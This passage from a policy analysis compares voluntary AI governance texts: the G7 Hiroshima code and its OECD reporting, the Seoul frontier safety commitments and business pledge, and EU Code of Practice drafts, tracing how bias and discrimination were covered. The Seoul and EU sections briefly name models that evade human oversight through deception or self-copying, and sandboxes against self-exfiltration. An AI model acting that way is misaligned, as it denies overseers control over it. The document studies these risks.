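The White House text came first, but American officials may have taken phrases for both documents from the draft that Vestager expected in June. The third passage is better evidence of the direction of borrowing. In the October consultation draft, the identifier had to come "without including user information". In the final code it "need not include user information", which is nearly the White House wording of July. So the drafters moved towards the American text in the last two weeks, as SIIA had urged them to do on watermarking.

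The code also contains wording left over from a company pledge. It refers to "organizations making these commitments", although no organisation was making any. It is also written as if every developer had trade secrets to use as a benchmark, which is odd in a document also addressed to universities and public bodies.

Copying explains neither the code's additions nor the places where the governments asked for less. The companies had promised "significant attention" to the hazards, but the governments asked only for "attention", and only "as appropriate". The companies had also committed to rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. The governments, negotiating without companies, kept the phrase "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" but only encouraged organisations to consider them, which is weaker than what the companies had already accepted. Perhaps they thought a bounty scheme was too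 much to ask of a university or a small firm.

### A code for organisations that had not signed

The seven companies at the White House made promises that they could later break, whereas the G7 governments made recommendations to organizations. The central sentence of the G7 code begins "We call on organizations", and governments also wrote the wording "organizations commit". Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) described the governments as asking their AI companies to commit.

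The code becomes a voluntary commitment only when an organisation endorses it, so a developer that has never endorsed it breaks no promise by ignoring it. Endorsing the code also requires less involvement than signing the commitments in Washington did, because an organisation can endorse the code as a whole without having negotiated, or perhaps closely read, each of its actions.

The governments themselves made one promise about the code, to develop proposals for monitoring it. The Commission's survey had asked who should do the monitoring. EY favoured a mix of self-assessment and outside checks, with independent verification for some high-risk and frontier cases.

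### The OECD reporting framework

The governments eventually set up a monitoring system that relies on self-reporting. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers asked the OECD to find ways to monitor the code. Twenty organisations in ten countries tried out a questionnaire that summer, according to a timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil-society group. The OECD opened the finished version, which has questions on each of the code's eleven actions, in February 2025.

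Companies had no seat when governments wrote the code, but they had a formal role in deciding what they would have to report about it. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 members of the task force that informed the reporting framework, and 14 of them are companies or parts of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The other three are a German AI research centre, France's national measurement laboratory and SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit. The list includes no civil-rights, consumer or child-protection group, though the OECD also reports input from civil society. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) describes the OECD as "informed by leading AI developers".

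Twenty-five organisations reported in the first round, in 2025. In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of the reports for the OECD. The analysis doesn't score each risk, but the OECD's summary of its ten main findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, indicates which areas the reports cover in more or less detail.

Organisations reported most on risk management and information security. Red-teaming, penetration testing and real-time monitoring of systems are common. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger technology firms focus on systemic risks. Only a few organisations are looking at security problems related to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks).

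Larger firms are piloting ways to mark AI-generated content, but few organisations have adopted them. Contact with civil society is less developed than contact with governments and academics. Bias appears in the summary only as a topic of safety research, alongside cybersecurity. Firms that serve consumers publish documentation on their models, while firms that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly in contracts.

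The findings on security look better than those of Wang and colleagues, who found that most White House signatories could document little about protecting model weights. Both can be true, because penetration testing protects a company's systems in general rather than model weights in particular, and the OECD publishes the organisations' own accounts without reviewing or verifying them. Hersey (2025) reported in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that answers also varied widely, partly because the form was so unstructured. Participants asked for clearer guidance but strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because it could penalise honesty.

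In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version with a more structured form and separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only deploy AI. It also covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026). By late November the OECD had published 35 reports for 2026, and more than 40 different organisations had reported over the two years. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those reporting. Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank had pledged in May, but their reports had not appeared. The OECD accepts submissions all year, so they may still come, but they will have missed the September deadline for its next analysis.

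Organisations seem more likely to report when their own country is promoting the scheme. Japan, which started the process, supplied nine of the 25 reports in 2025, and France supplied none. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the new version, ten of the 35 reports came from French organisations, including RATP, the Paris transport operator. A Korean preparatory school has reported in both years. The governments wrote the code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but the reports come from a broader group, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how many frontier developers follow the code.

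### Why the code is broad

One argument for why a text negotiated by governments covers more risks is that each government brings laws and values it already has to defend, and a text they can all accept will mention most of these. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, compared the code with AI rules in the member states and found a high degree of compatibility. They also argue that the G7 is a natural place to write human rights and the rule of law into AI governance because all its members are democracies, unlike those of the United Nations and the AI safety summits. The EU was not on the list of governments consulted on the White House commitments but took part in writing the code, and data protection is one of the subjects that gained most. This is consistent with the argument, although no document shows that the EU asked for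 data protection to be covered.

The objection is that this breadth was easy to achieve. No company had to accept the clause on human rights or the one on copyright, so the drafters could add subjects without bargaining over the burden each would place on developers. The depth scores support the objection, since the governments added several risks but scored no higher than 2 on any of the four groups. Japan's remark about abstraction also supports it. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, considered it "a great achievement" to have included even "a certain level of specificity".

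But the drafting of action 11 suggests that companies expected the additions to place some burden on them. Otherwise, SIIA would have had little reason to contest the wording on training data. The governments had proposed that organisations "commit to implementing" safeguards for copyrighted material and carry out audits. Two weeks later, the text no longer included the audits, and the safeguards were optional. The code still covered copyright, but with weaker commitments.

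## The Seoul commitments: a safety summit and sixteen companies

The G7 governments had lengthened the American list of risks. Two days after they published the Hiroshima code, the UK government opened the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with a much shorter list. A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept this narrower focus. There, sixteen companies agreed to set limits on the risk they would accept from a model, and not to develop any model they could not keep within those limits.

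### The British choice of subject

The UK government's guide *AI Safety Summit* (2023), first issued in September, set two dangers of frontier AI as the event's focus. One was misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and the other was loss of human control over advanced systems. The guide also mentioned misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, but the government thought these were best addressed through existing international processes and each country's own policies.

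Eight months before the Seoul text, the UK government announced that it would leave bias to others. It then co-hosted a summit whose company commitments do not mention bias.

Consultation did not change the summit's focus. The UK government invited only about 100 participants to Bletchley but held or supported 24 other events beforehand. According to its summary of those events, people broadly agreed with the choice of risks but also raised others, including deepfakes, job losses and discrimination by biased systems. Participants at the summit also discussed AI's wider effects on society, as the government said in its chair's statement, but they described misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing.

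The companies had some influence on the subject, at least on its vocabulary. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* traces the term "frontier AI" to an OpenAI white paper of July 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then adopted it for the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing ones. British officials wrote "match or exceed", which also covered the best models already in use. The Seoul commitments repeat the British definition almost word for word.

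The hosts had also seen companies act slowly on promises made at Bletchley. Eight of the later Seoul signatories agreed there to deepen access to their models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. By late April 2024, three of four major developers had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, the access they had promised, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a month later.

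### Two hosts and no named drafter

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of Britain and President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, the summit's hosts, chaired an online session for world leaders on 21 May 2024. Their governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments the same day, and ministers met in Seoul on 22 May.

No public account names the drafter, and the hosts' announcement leaves the question open.

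In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the central idea of the Seoul commitments, that companies publish policies linking such abilities to specific safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first example to September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore summarised the Seoul text as a promise to make responsible scaling policies. OpenAI's Anna Makanju presented the text as a way to spread practices like OpenAI's own.

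The central promise therefore required relatively little change from three leading companies, which had already made a version of it, and more from the other thirteen. This is consistent with the leaders having shaped the text, but British officials could equally have read their published policies and asked the other companies to match them.

The sixteen signatories came from more countries than the companies at the White House. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists nine from the United States, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. Four more companies, two American and two Chinese, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline for publishing a safety framework.

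A Chinese company accepted the commitments, although its government did not sign the parallel ministerial statement. China took part in the discussions in Seoul but is not among the 27 countries listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two other large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have never signed the commitments.

### The eight commitments

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The text groups eight commitments under three outcomes: risk management, accountability and transparency.

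| Commitment | Outcome | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| I | Managing risk | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| II | Managing risk | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close a model is to them |
| III | Managing risk | Explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds |
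| IV | Managing risk | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, neither develop nor deploy the model |
| V | Managing risk | Keep investing in its ability to do all this |
| VI | Accountability | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources |
| VII | Transparency | Publish information on how it carries out commitments I to VI, with exceptions |
| VIII | Transparency | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its framework |

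For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests each model for signs of that ability. If a model has it, the company needs stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If no available safeguard brings the remaining risk below the threshold, commitment IV rules out developing or deploying the model.

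Because of this stopping condition, the Seoul text scores 3 for depth on catastrophic risk, higher than both the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code.

But the companies set the thresholds themselves, so a company that sets its threshold high enough will never have to stop. The companies should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and explain how they chose each threshold. Tech Monitor pointed out at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition.

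The text doesn't define "severe risks" either, and unlike the White House commitments, it doesn't mention any type of weapon. In their own statement the next day, ministers gave the examples of models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves.

Another clause weakens the stopping condition further. Because the science is still developing, the companies' approaches to all eight commitments "may evolve in the future", as long as the companies publish the changes and their reasons. So a company could loosen its stopping rule and argue that it was still following the Seoul text.

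The Seoul commitments address security in two places. Commitment III gives robust controls on unreleased model weights as an example of a safeguard. A separate paragraph on current best practice includes investing in cybersecurity and protection against insider threats, and giving outsiders incentives to report flaws. The Seoul text scores 2 on security, the same as the White House text, although the White House text was more specific about limiting staff access.

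Transparency arguably earns a 3. The companies promised a public document with stated contents by a known date, so outsiders could check whether each had produced it. Commitment VII would score only 2 by itself, because it allows a company to withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company should still share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) criticised this promise as underspecified and proposed that companies tell government AI safety institutes about early signs of dangerous capabilities as soon as internal tests find them, before release.

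Commitment VIII demands very little. Because of the words "if at all", a company could explain that no outsider takes part and still comply.

The text scores 0 on bias. The closest it comes is a promise to prioritise research on "societal risks", in the best-practice paragraph that uses the White House headings. The Seoul drafters cut the phrases on bias, fairness and privacy from those headings, and replaced red-teaming for societal and other risks with red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". Copying can explain the rest of the paragraph but not these changes, which match the scope that the British government had announced for Bletchley.

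### A second text in the same week

On 22 May, fourteen companies adopted the Seoul AI Business Pledge at a side event called the AI Global Forum. Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) summarised its aim as "equal benefit to people".

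The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), available in full in "The World and Japan" Database, follows the three aims that the Korean government promoted at the summit: safety, innovation and inclusion. Eight companies signed both the pledge and the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung. Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce and SK Telecom signed only the pledge, and Cisco joined them in August.

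| Subject | Frontier commitments | Business pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risks and a stopping condition | Yes | No |
| A published safety framework with a deadline | Yes | No |
| Security of model weights | Yes | No |
| Incentives for outsiders to report flaws | Yes | No |
| Public reports on what models can and can't do | Yes | No |
| An account of outsiders' part in risk assessment | Yes | No |
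| Research on societal risks | Yes | No |
| Response to safety incidents | No | Yes |
| Disinformation as a threat to democracy | No | Yes |
| Support for small firms, start-ups and traditional industries | No | Yes |
| Education, training and jobs | No | Yes |
| Access for developing countries and marginalised communities | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment and internal governance | Yes | Yes |
| Ways to identify AI-generated content | Yes | Yes |
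| Bias and discrimination | No | No |

The last row may be surprising because the pledge emphasizes inclusion. The companies promised services for "socially vulnerable groups" and solutions that suit local cultures, but they did not promise to check whether their models treat those groups unfairly.

The two texts differ in much more than their signatories:

- **Host:** Britain and Korea announced the frontier commitments together, while a Korean minister announced the pledge.
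- **Purpose:** The commitments are about controlling severe risks. The pledge is also about growing the AI industry and spreading its benefits.
- **Technology:** The commitments apply only to frontier models, and the pledge to AI in general.
- **Setting:** One belonged to the main summit and the other to a side event.
- **Order:** The pledge came a day later and cites the commitments, so its drafters could leave severe risks to the earlier text.
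- **Form:** Only the commitments require a document by a set date.

The eight companies that signed both presumably held the same views on AI risk each time, yet they accepted two different lists of subjects. This suggests that the host and the purpose influenced which subjects were covered. The other signatories may have influenced this too, since telecoms firms and software vendors have more use for promises about services and skills than for rules on frontier models. Because all these factors differed at once, the comparison can't separate their effects.

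### Which companies published a framework

METR found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. Ten were among the original sixteen, and the other two were Nvidia and Magic. The total was still twelve in December 2025.

| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
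| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a frontier AI safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It also lists IBM and Samsung as special cases. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

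Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfil the promise. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original sixteen companies on the components of the Seoul text. It judged that ten had failed to fulfil every component in public, including Meta and xAI, both on METR's list of publishers. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks shows which parts were missing, though it did not assess the quality of the parts that were present. Eleven frameworks covered the security of model weights, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies had thresholds and both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

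*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, sets a much higher standard. It scores the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low marks. The scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, because the criteria include things the commitments never required, such as internal audit.

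Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. Most frameworks also let the company decide whether to pause.

### Retreat from the promise to stop

By mid-2026, some of the companies with the strongest frameworks had weakened their promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had loosened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic moved pausing into its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

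Whether this breaks the Seoul commitments is debatable. Commitment IV contains no exception for competition, but the clause on evolving approaches lets companies revise how they meet it and requires them to explain their reasons publicly. The SaferAI researchers found that earlier revisions had sometimes weakened commitments without a clear justification, which is harder to defend under that clause. Frequent changes also make a framework hard to follow. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, five of them from version 3.0 onwards.

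Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. On safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) a D- and Mistral an F. These seven companies had all signed the commitments in Seoul, but Z.ai and Mistral had still not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline.

The grades warrant some caution. The index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so it is not a fully independent check on SaferAI's results, and some of its information on how far companies have implemented their frameworks comes from the companies themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises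 companies that release their model weights. These concerns do not affect the finding that two signatories had published nothing.

Their leaders' opinions do not explain the omission. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", whereas Peng Zhang, who heads Z.ai, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Legal pressure may have more effect in future, since some jurisdictions now require safety frameworks.

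### The argument over a narrow subject

Critics objected to the British definition of safety as soon as it appeared. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that focusing on frontier AI could mean overlooking many other harms. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy as other priorities. Andrew Strait, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, had already dismissed the term "frontier model" because its meaning kept changing and it let existing models escape regulation. Strait's complaint applies better to the companies' definition than to the British one.

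The British government replied that other processes were already dealing with bias and that the summit should not duplicate them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, pointed out that one of the processes it cited, its own white paper on AI regulation, "makes no regulatory changes". The Hiroshima code did cover bias, but no company had to accept it.

A better defence of the narrow subject is that it made precise promises possible. The hosts did not say this explicitly, though Tom Lue of Google DeepMind praised "focused" summits in the British announcement. The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to making the argument when it describes company frameworks as covering a narrow set of severe, irreversible risks, with clear thresholds for a possible pause. A company that promises to stop has to define the point at which it will stop, which is easier for one danger than for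 every harm AI might do. A short list of risks may also have helped sixteen companies from six countries agree, given how much those countries' laws on discrimination differ.

The drafters could still have added a plain promise to test for bias alongside the stopping condition. Discrimination is also easier to measure in some respects than a model's ability to help build a bioweapon, because testers can compare error rates between groups without running a dangerous experiment.

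Two companies added discrimination to their frameworks anyway. Cohere's covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and Nvidia's covers large-scale unlawful discrimination. METR found no capability thresholds in either framework, which fits the argument for keeping the commitments to a narrow subject. But Naver's framework, which concentrates on misuse and loss of control, has none either, and SaferAI still found the thresholds in the other nine frameworks too vague.

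## The EU Code of Practice: about a thousand participants

No public evidence suggests that civil-society groups helped write the Seoul commitments, which do not mention bias. By contrast, civil-rights groups, child-protection organisations, authors' associations and academics had formal roles alongside the companies in developing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The EU code is therefore a test of whether including such groups is enough to get discrimination covered in detail.

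The first two drafts of the code required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft made this optional, and the final text of July 2025 only partly reversed that change. Campaigners say the requirement was weakened because the biggest AI companies had privileged access, which the European Commission denies.

### What the AI Act required

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document each model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models "with systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to be in this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

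Because these duties are short and general, Article 56 requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate a code that spells them out. A company can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance or find another adequate way to do so.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest*, which opened on 30 July 2024, invited model providers (the companies that develop general-purpose models), firms that build products on those models, civil-society groups, copyright holders, academics and other experts. Article 56 of the AI Act gives model providers a larger role than the other groups. The AI Office may invite all model providers to take part in drawing up the code, while the other groups "may support the process".

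Everyone the AI Office accepted joined the plenary, which met online and had four working groups:

- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks
- technical measures against those risks, including cybersecurity
- risk management and governance inside companies

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The AI Office picked them from volunteers, and its criteria included having no financial interest in the outcome. They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about loss of control over AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The group's main task was to merge the participants' comments into a draft. The AI Office gave the group legal advice and specified in its call that the working group on risk assessment would start from a list of risks that the AI Office had proposed.

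Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and almost 430 submissions had already arrived. The chairs then published three drafts, in November, December and March. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

### The plenary and the provider workshops

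Model providers attended the plenary with all the other participants and also met the chairs in separate workshops during each drafting round. The AI Office explained the separate workshops by saying that providers are the "main addressees" of the code.

The Commission's pages on the process give the total number of participants but no breakdown by type, so industry's share of the plenary is uncertain. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the organisations on the reported list of workshop invitees. That figure covers only the workshops, so it doesn't conflict with estimates that put industry at about a fifth of the plenary.

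Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, so the thousand participants included many people from the same organisations. If fifteen companies were nearly half of the workshop invitees, there were a little over thirty invitees, or less than a tenth of the approved organisations. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, while campaigners complained that the developers had exclusive access to the chairs. Both complaints described the numbers accurately.

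### The list of risks, draft by draft

The list of systemic risks matters most for coverage, because companies must analyse, test and reduce only the risks they identify as systemic. The table shows how the treatment of each risk changed. "Mandatory" means every signatory must treat the risk as systemic, and "must consider" means a signatory must think about the risk but may decide it isn't systemic.

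| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyberattacks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
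| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Must consider |
| Privacy and other fundamental rights | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed six mandatory risks. The sixth, which is not in the table, was the use of models to automate AI research. It became part of loss of control in the second draft. In the first draft, they also asked participants how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

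The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) asked the chairs to broaden the entry on discrimination, which covered only "large-scale" and "illegal" discrimination. It argued that "large-scale" could make discrimination against small minorities a lower priority, and that nobody yet knows how discrimination law applies to these models. The chairs kept both words. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they added examples, such as the widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions, and excluded deliberate misuse.

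The second draft also introduced a class of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy violations and child sexual abuse material. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this two-tier list as the start of the weakening. The list did create a lower tier to which discrimination could be moved. But it was a small improvement for the other rights, because companies would now "commit to considering" such risks, whereas under the first draft they "may identify" them.

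In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". Companies would have to assess it only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The final text is a compromise. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four "specified systemic risks", the first four rows of the table. Signatories must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In doing so, they "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

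The company then decides which of these risks are systemic. Suppose it finds that its model rates job applicants from one ethnic group lower than equally qualified applicants from another. The second draft would have required it to analyse discrimination as a systemic risk. Under the final text it has to consider the problem, but it could conclude that older and weaker models have the same fault and that the risk is therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities. Most of the chapter's testing and mitigation requirements would then not apply to that risk, though the company would still have to report to the AI Office how it identified its risks.

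Discrimination is therefore the only risk in the table that ended lower than it began. It would have scored 3 for depth in the first two drafts, because companies had to set conditions under which they would not proceed for every mandatory risk, but it scores 2 in the final text. Privacy and child sexual abuse material ended roughly where they had been in December, and child sexual abuse material was never on the mandatory list.

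### Outside testing, publication and security

Among the code's other demanding provisions, those on public reporting shrank, but those on outside testing and security did not change in the same way. If company pressure had steadily weakened the code, all three should have shrunk.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Needed if the model may add new risks, or if the company lacks expertise | Needed unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or no qualified evaluator can be found |
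| Publication | The company's safety framework and its report on each model | The framework and the report, or a similar document | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Security | Measures in proportion to the risk, with the standard left open | A named outside benchmark | Protection against a defined type of attacker |

The second draft records what each side wanted on outside testing. Providers argued that there were still too few qualified testers and feared that the rule would become a requirement for approval before release. Others insisted on mandatory testing. In response, the chairs limited the cases in which a company needs outside assessors and made clear that companies could disagree with the assessors' recommendations.

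The final rule is at least as strict as that compromise. A company can skip outside testing if it shows that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, using benchmark scores and the absence of any materially different risk scenario. It can also skip testing if it finds no qualified evaluator after a real search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues also bar companies from storing or analysing the evaluators' test runs without permission.

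The companies did better on publication. Providers objected that publishing a report on each model was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, so the chairs let them substitute a system card, which many developers already publish with a new model. After the third draft, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that the code "dramatically limits" transparency. The final text requires companies to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, but the AI Office receives the full, unredacted safety framework within five business days of its adoption.

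The chairs first asked participants which security standard to use. The second draft chose level 3 on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. That level requires protection against well-resourced non-state attackers. The final chapter describes such an attacker as about ten experienced professionals working for several months on one operation with a budget of up to €1 million. It adds measures such as 256-bit encryption of model weights, background checks on staff, and sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems.

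### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation at the end of April 2025, while the chairs were writing the final version. They relied on interviews, many of them anonymous, and on confidential lobby papers.

Civil-society participants could not speak or write comments during working-group meetings. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Sources told the investigators that the AI Office sometimes avoided controversial questions, and that participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. The deadline to apply for a speaking slot on a document sometimes passed before the document had arrived. These rules were hardest on organisations that had one or two people to follow the whole process.

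The investigators also objected to the AI Office's consultants. Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies had a contract to support the drafting. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to a group that worked with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the same three companies were paying members of the Centre. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments before they were used in the drafting. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman.

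The third part is the most serious because it links lobbying to a specific change. In papers sent to EU member states, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk, and the next draft made it optional.

In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a stronger accusation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, writing that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, so he may well have had good sources, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no dates or documents.

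The Commission rejected the campaigners' charge. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's call, which promised providers workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". A stronger defence is that the separate workshops were public knowledge from the start and that the Act gives providers a special role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all.

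### The dispute over fundamental rights

The optional appendix in the third draft prompted a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The signatories of 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19, the European branch of the Center for Democracy & Technology and the European Writers' Council. They argued that the appendix let companies choose risks instead of looking for them, and that outside evaluators would examine only the risks the company had selected.

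The letter answers three arguments for the change, the first of which comes from an explainer that the chairs published with the draft.

The chairs wanted to make compliance easy by building on a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". Companies had published several of these a month earlier under the Seoul commitments, so this choice tended to carry Seoul's narrow focus into the EU code. The signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks the chairs cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. A company's existing practice is also a poor guide to what a new law requires.

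Discrimination often becomes visible only in a finished product. The maker of a hiring tool can test it on realistic applications, whereas the developer of the underlying model may not know that anyone will use it for hiring. The signatories accepted that others have duties too, but argued that the Act still requires model providers to assess systemic risks. They also pointed out that some of these risks depend on how a developer trains and fine-tunes the model, which the maker of the hiring tool can't easily change.

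Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On a strict reading, this excludes discrimination, because much weaker models can also discriminate. But the same article lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) adds that recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, acknowledges international approaches that identify harmful bias and discrimination as risks. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also objected to the strict reading.

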